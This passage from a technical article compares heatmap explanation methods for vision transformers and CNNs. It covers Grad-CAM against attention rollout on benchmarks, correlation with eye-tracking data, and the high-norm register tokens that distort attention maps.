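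Poolpol and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, from their breast MRI classifier. When they removed patches by making the network ignore them, Grad-CAM was among the two best methods. To compare the gradient methods fairly with attention maps, which are the same for every class, they also made versions of the gradient methods that don't depend on the class. These averaged the maps for all three classes and used absolute gradients:

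| Ranking of patches | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |

Without information about the class, Grad-CAM was worse than the two attention methods. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from explaining a particular class, which attention weights alone can't do. Some of the drop in performance may come from using absolute gradients, which count evidence against a class as evidence for it.

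The version of Grad-CAM that Chefer and colleagues adapted had done worst in their masking tests. The two results don't contradict each other, because they also came from different networks, images and tests. A claim that Grad-CAM does or doesn't work on ViTs means little without those details.

### Comparing heatmaps with where people look

Stefani and colleagues compared heatmaps from CNNs and ViTs with eye-tracking records for chest X-rays, photographs of birds and pictures of facial expressions. None of the networks was trained on the eye-tracking records. The CNNs' heatmaps were more spread out and correlated well with people's gaze in general settings. The ViTs' heatmaps concentrated on small details that distinguish one class from another.

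The difference does not establish that CNNs look at images more as people do, because Stefani and colleagues used different heatmap methods for the two kinds of network. They used Grad-CAM and the related methods Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM for the CNNs, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for the ViTs. Methods in the Grad-CAM family produce broad patches because they enlarge a coarse grid. The difference could therefore come from the heatmap methods, the networks or both, and finding out would require using the same method on both kinds of network.

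The choice of similarity measure also matters. For Vision Mamba, which processes patches as a sequence without attention, the heatmaps overlapped almost completely with the gaze maps by one measure but had almost no correlation with them by another. The two results are compatible. For example, a heatmap might divide its brightness among four regions as 26%, 26%, 24% and 24%, while people divide their gaze as 26%, 24%, 26% and 24%. The two distributions are nearly identical, but their correlation is 0 because the small differences between regions don't match.

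### High-norm tokens in attention maps

Attention maps have a fault that the CNN methods don't have. In many large ViTs, a few patches of plain background, such as sky, attract a lot of attention. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these patches to tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). About 2% of the tokens in the networks examined had a norm roughly ten times that of the others.

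These tokens contained less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, and more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches as storage. A bright spot in the sky can therefore correctly show where the class token drew its information, even though that information isn't about the sky. The spot also makes the rest of the map look dim. If one patch receives ten times as much attention as any other, rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 leaves all the others at 0.1 or below.

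Their remedy was to add extra tokens, called registers, which take part in attention but belong to no patch. Networks trained with registers no longer produced the outliers, and their attention maps were smoother. This requires retraining the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid retraining. A small number of neurons cause the large norms, and moving their activity to one extra, untrained token while the network runs has a similar effect.

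Registers add a step to making a heatmap. A network with 196 patches, a class token and four registers has 201 tokens, and a program has to remove the five extra tokens before arranging the rest in a grid.

### Results that apply only to plain ViTs

The last layer's maps are blank because a plain ViT classifies from its class token. Many later transformers have no class token. Swin, for example, averages its last tokens, so every position receives a gradient and Grad-CAM at that layer works much as it does in a ResNet. Likewise, Grad-CAM's good result on ViT-B/16 is little evidence of how well it works on EfficientViT.

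Methods designed for transformers can be even more restricted. Besides attention rollout, Nishankar and colleagues tested AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation with special rules for softmax attention. Like rollout, it ran only on ViT-B/16, because its published rules don't cover the kinds of attention used in the other transformers. AttnLRP scored 0.83 in the pointing game, below Grad-CAM's 0.93. Rollout scored 0.64, close to chance. Rollout's maps were by far the most stable, but they were also nearly flat, which left them little room to change.
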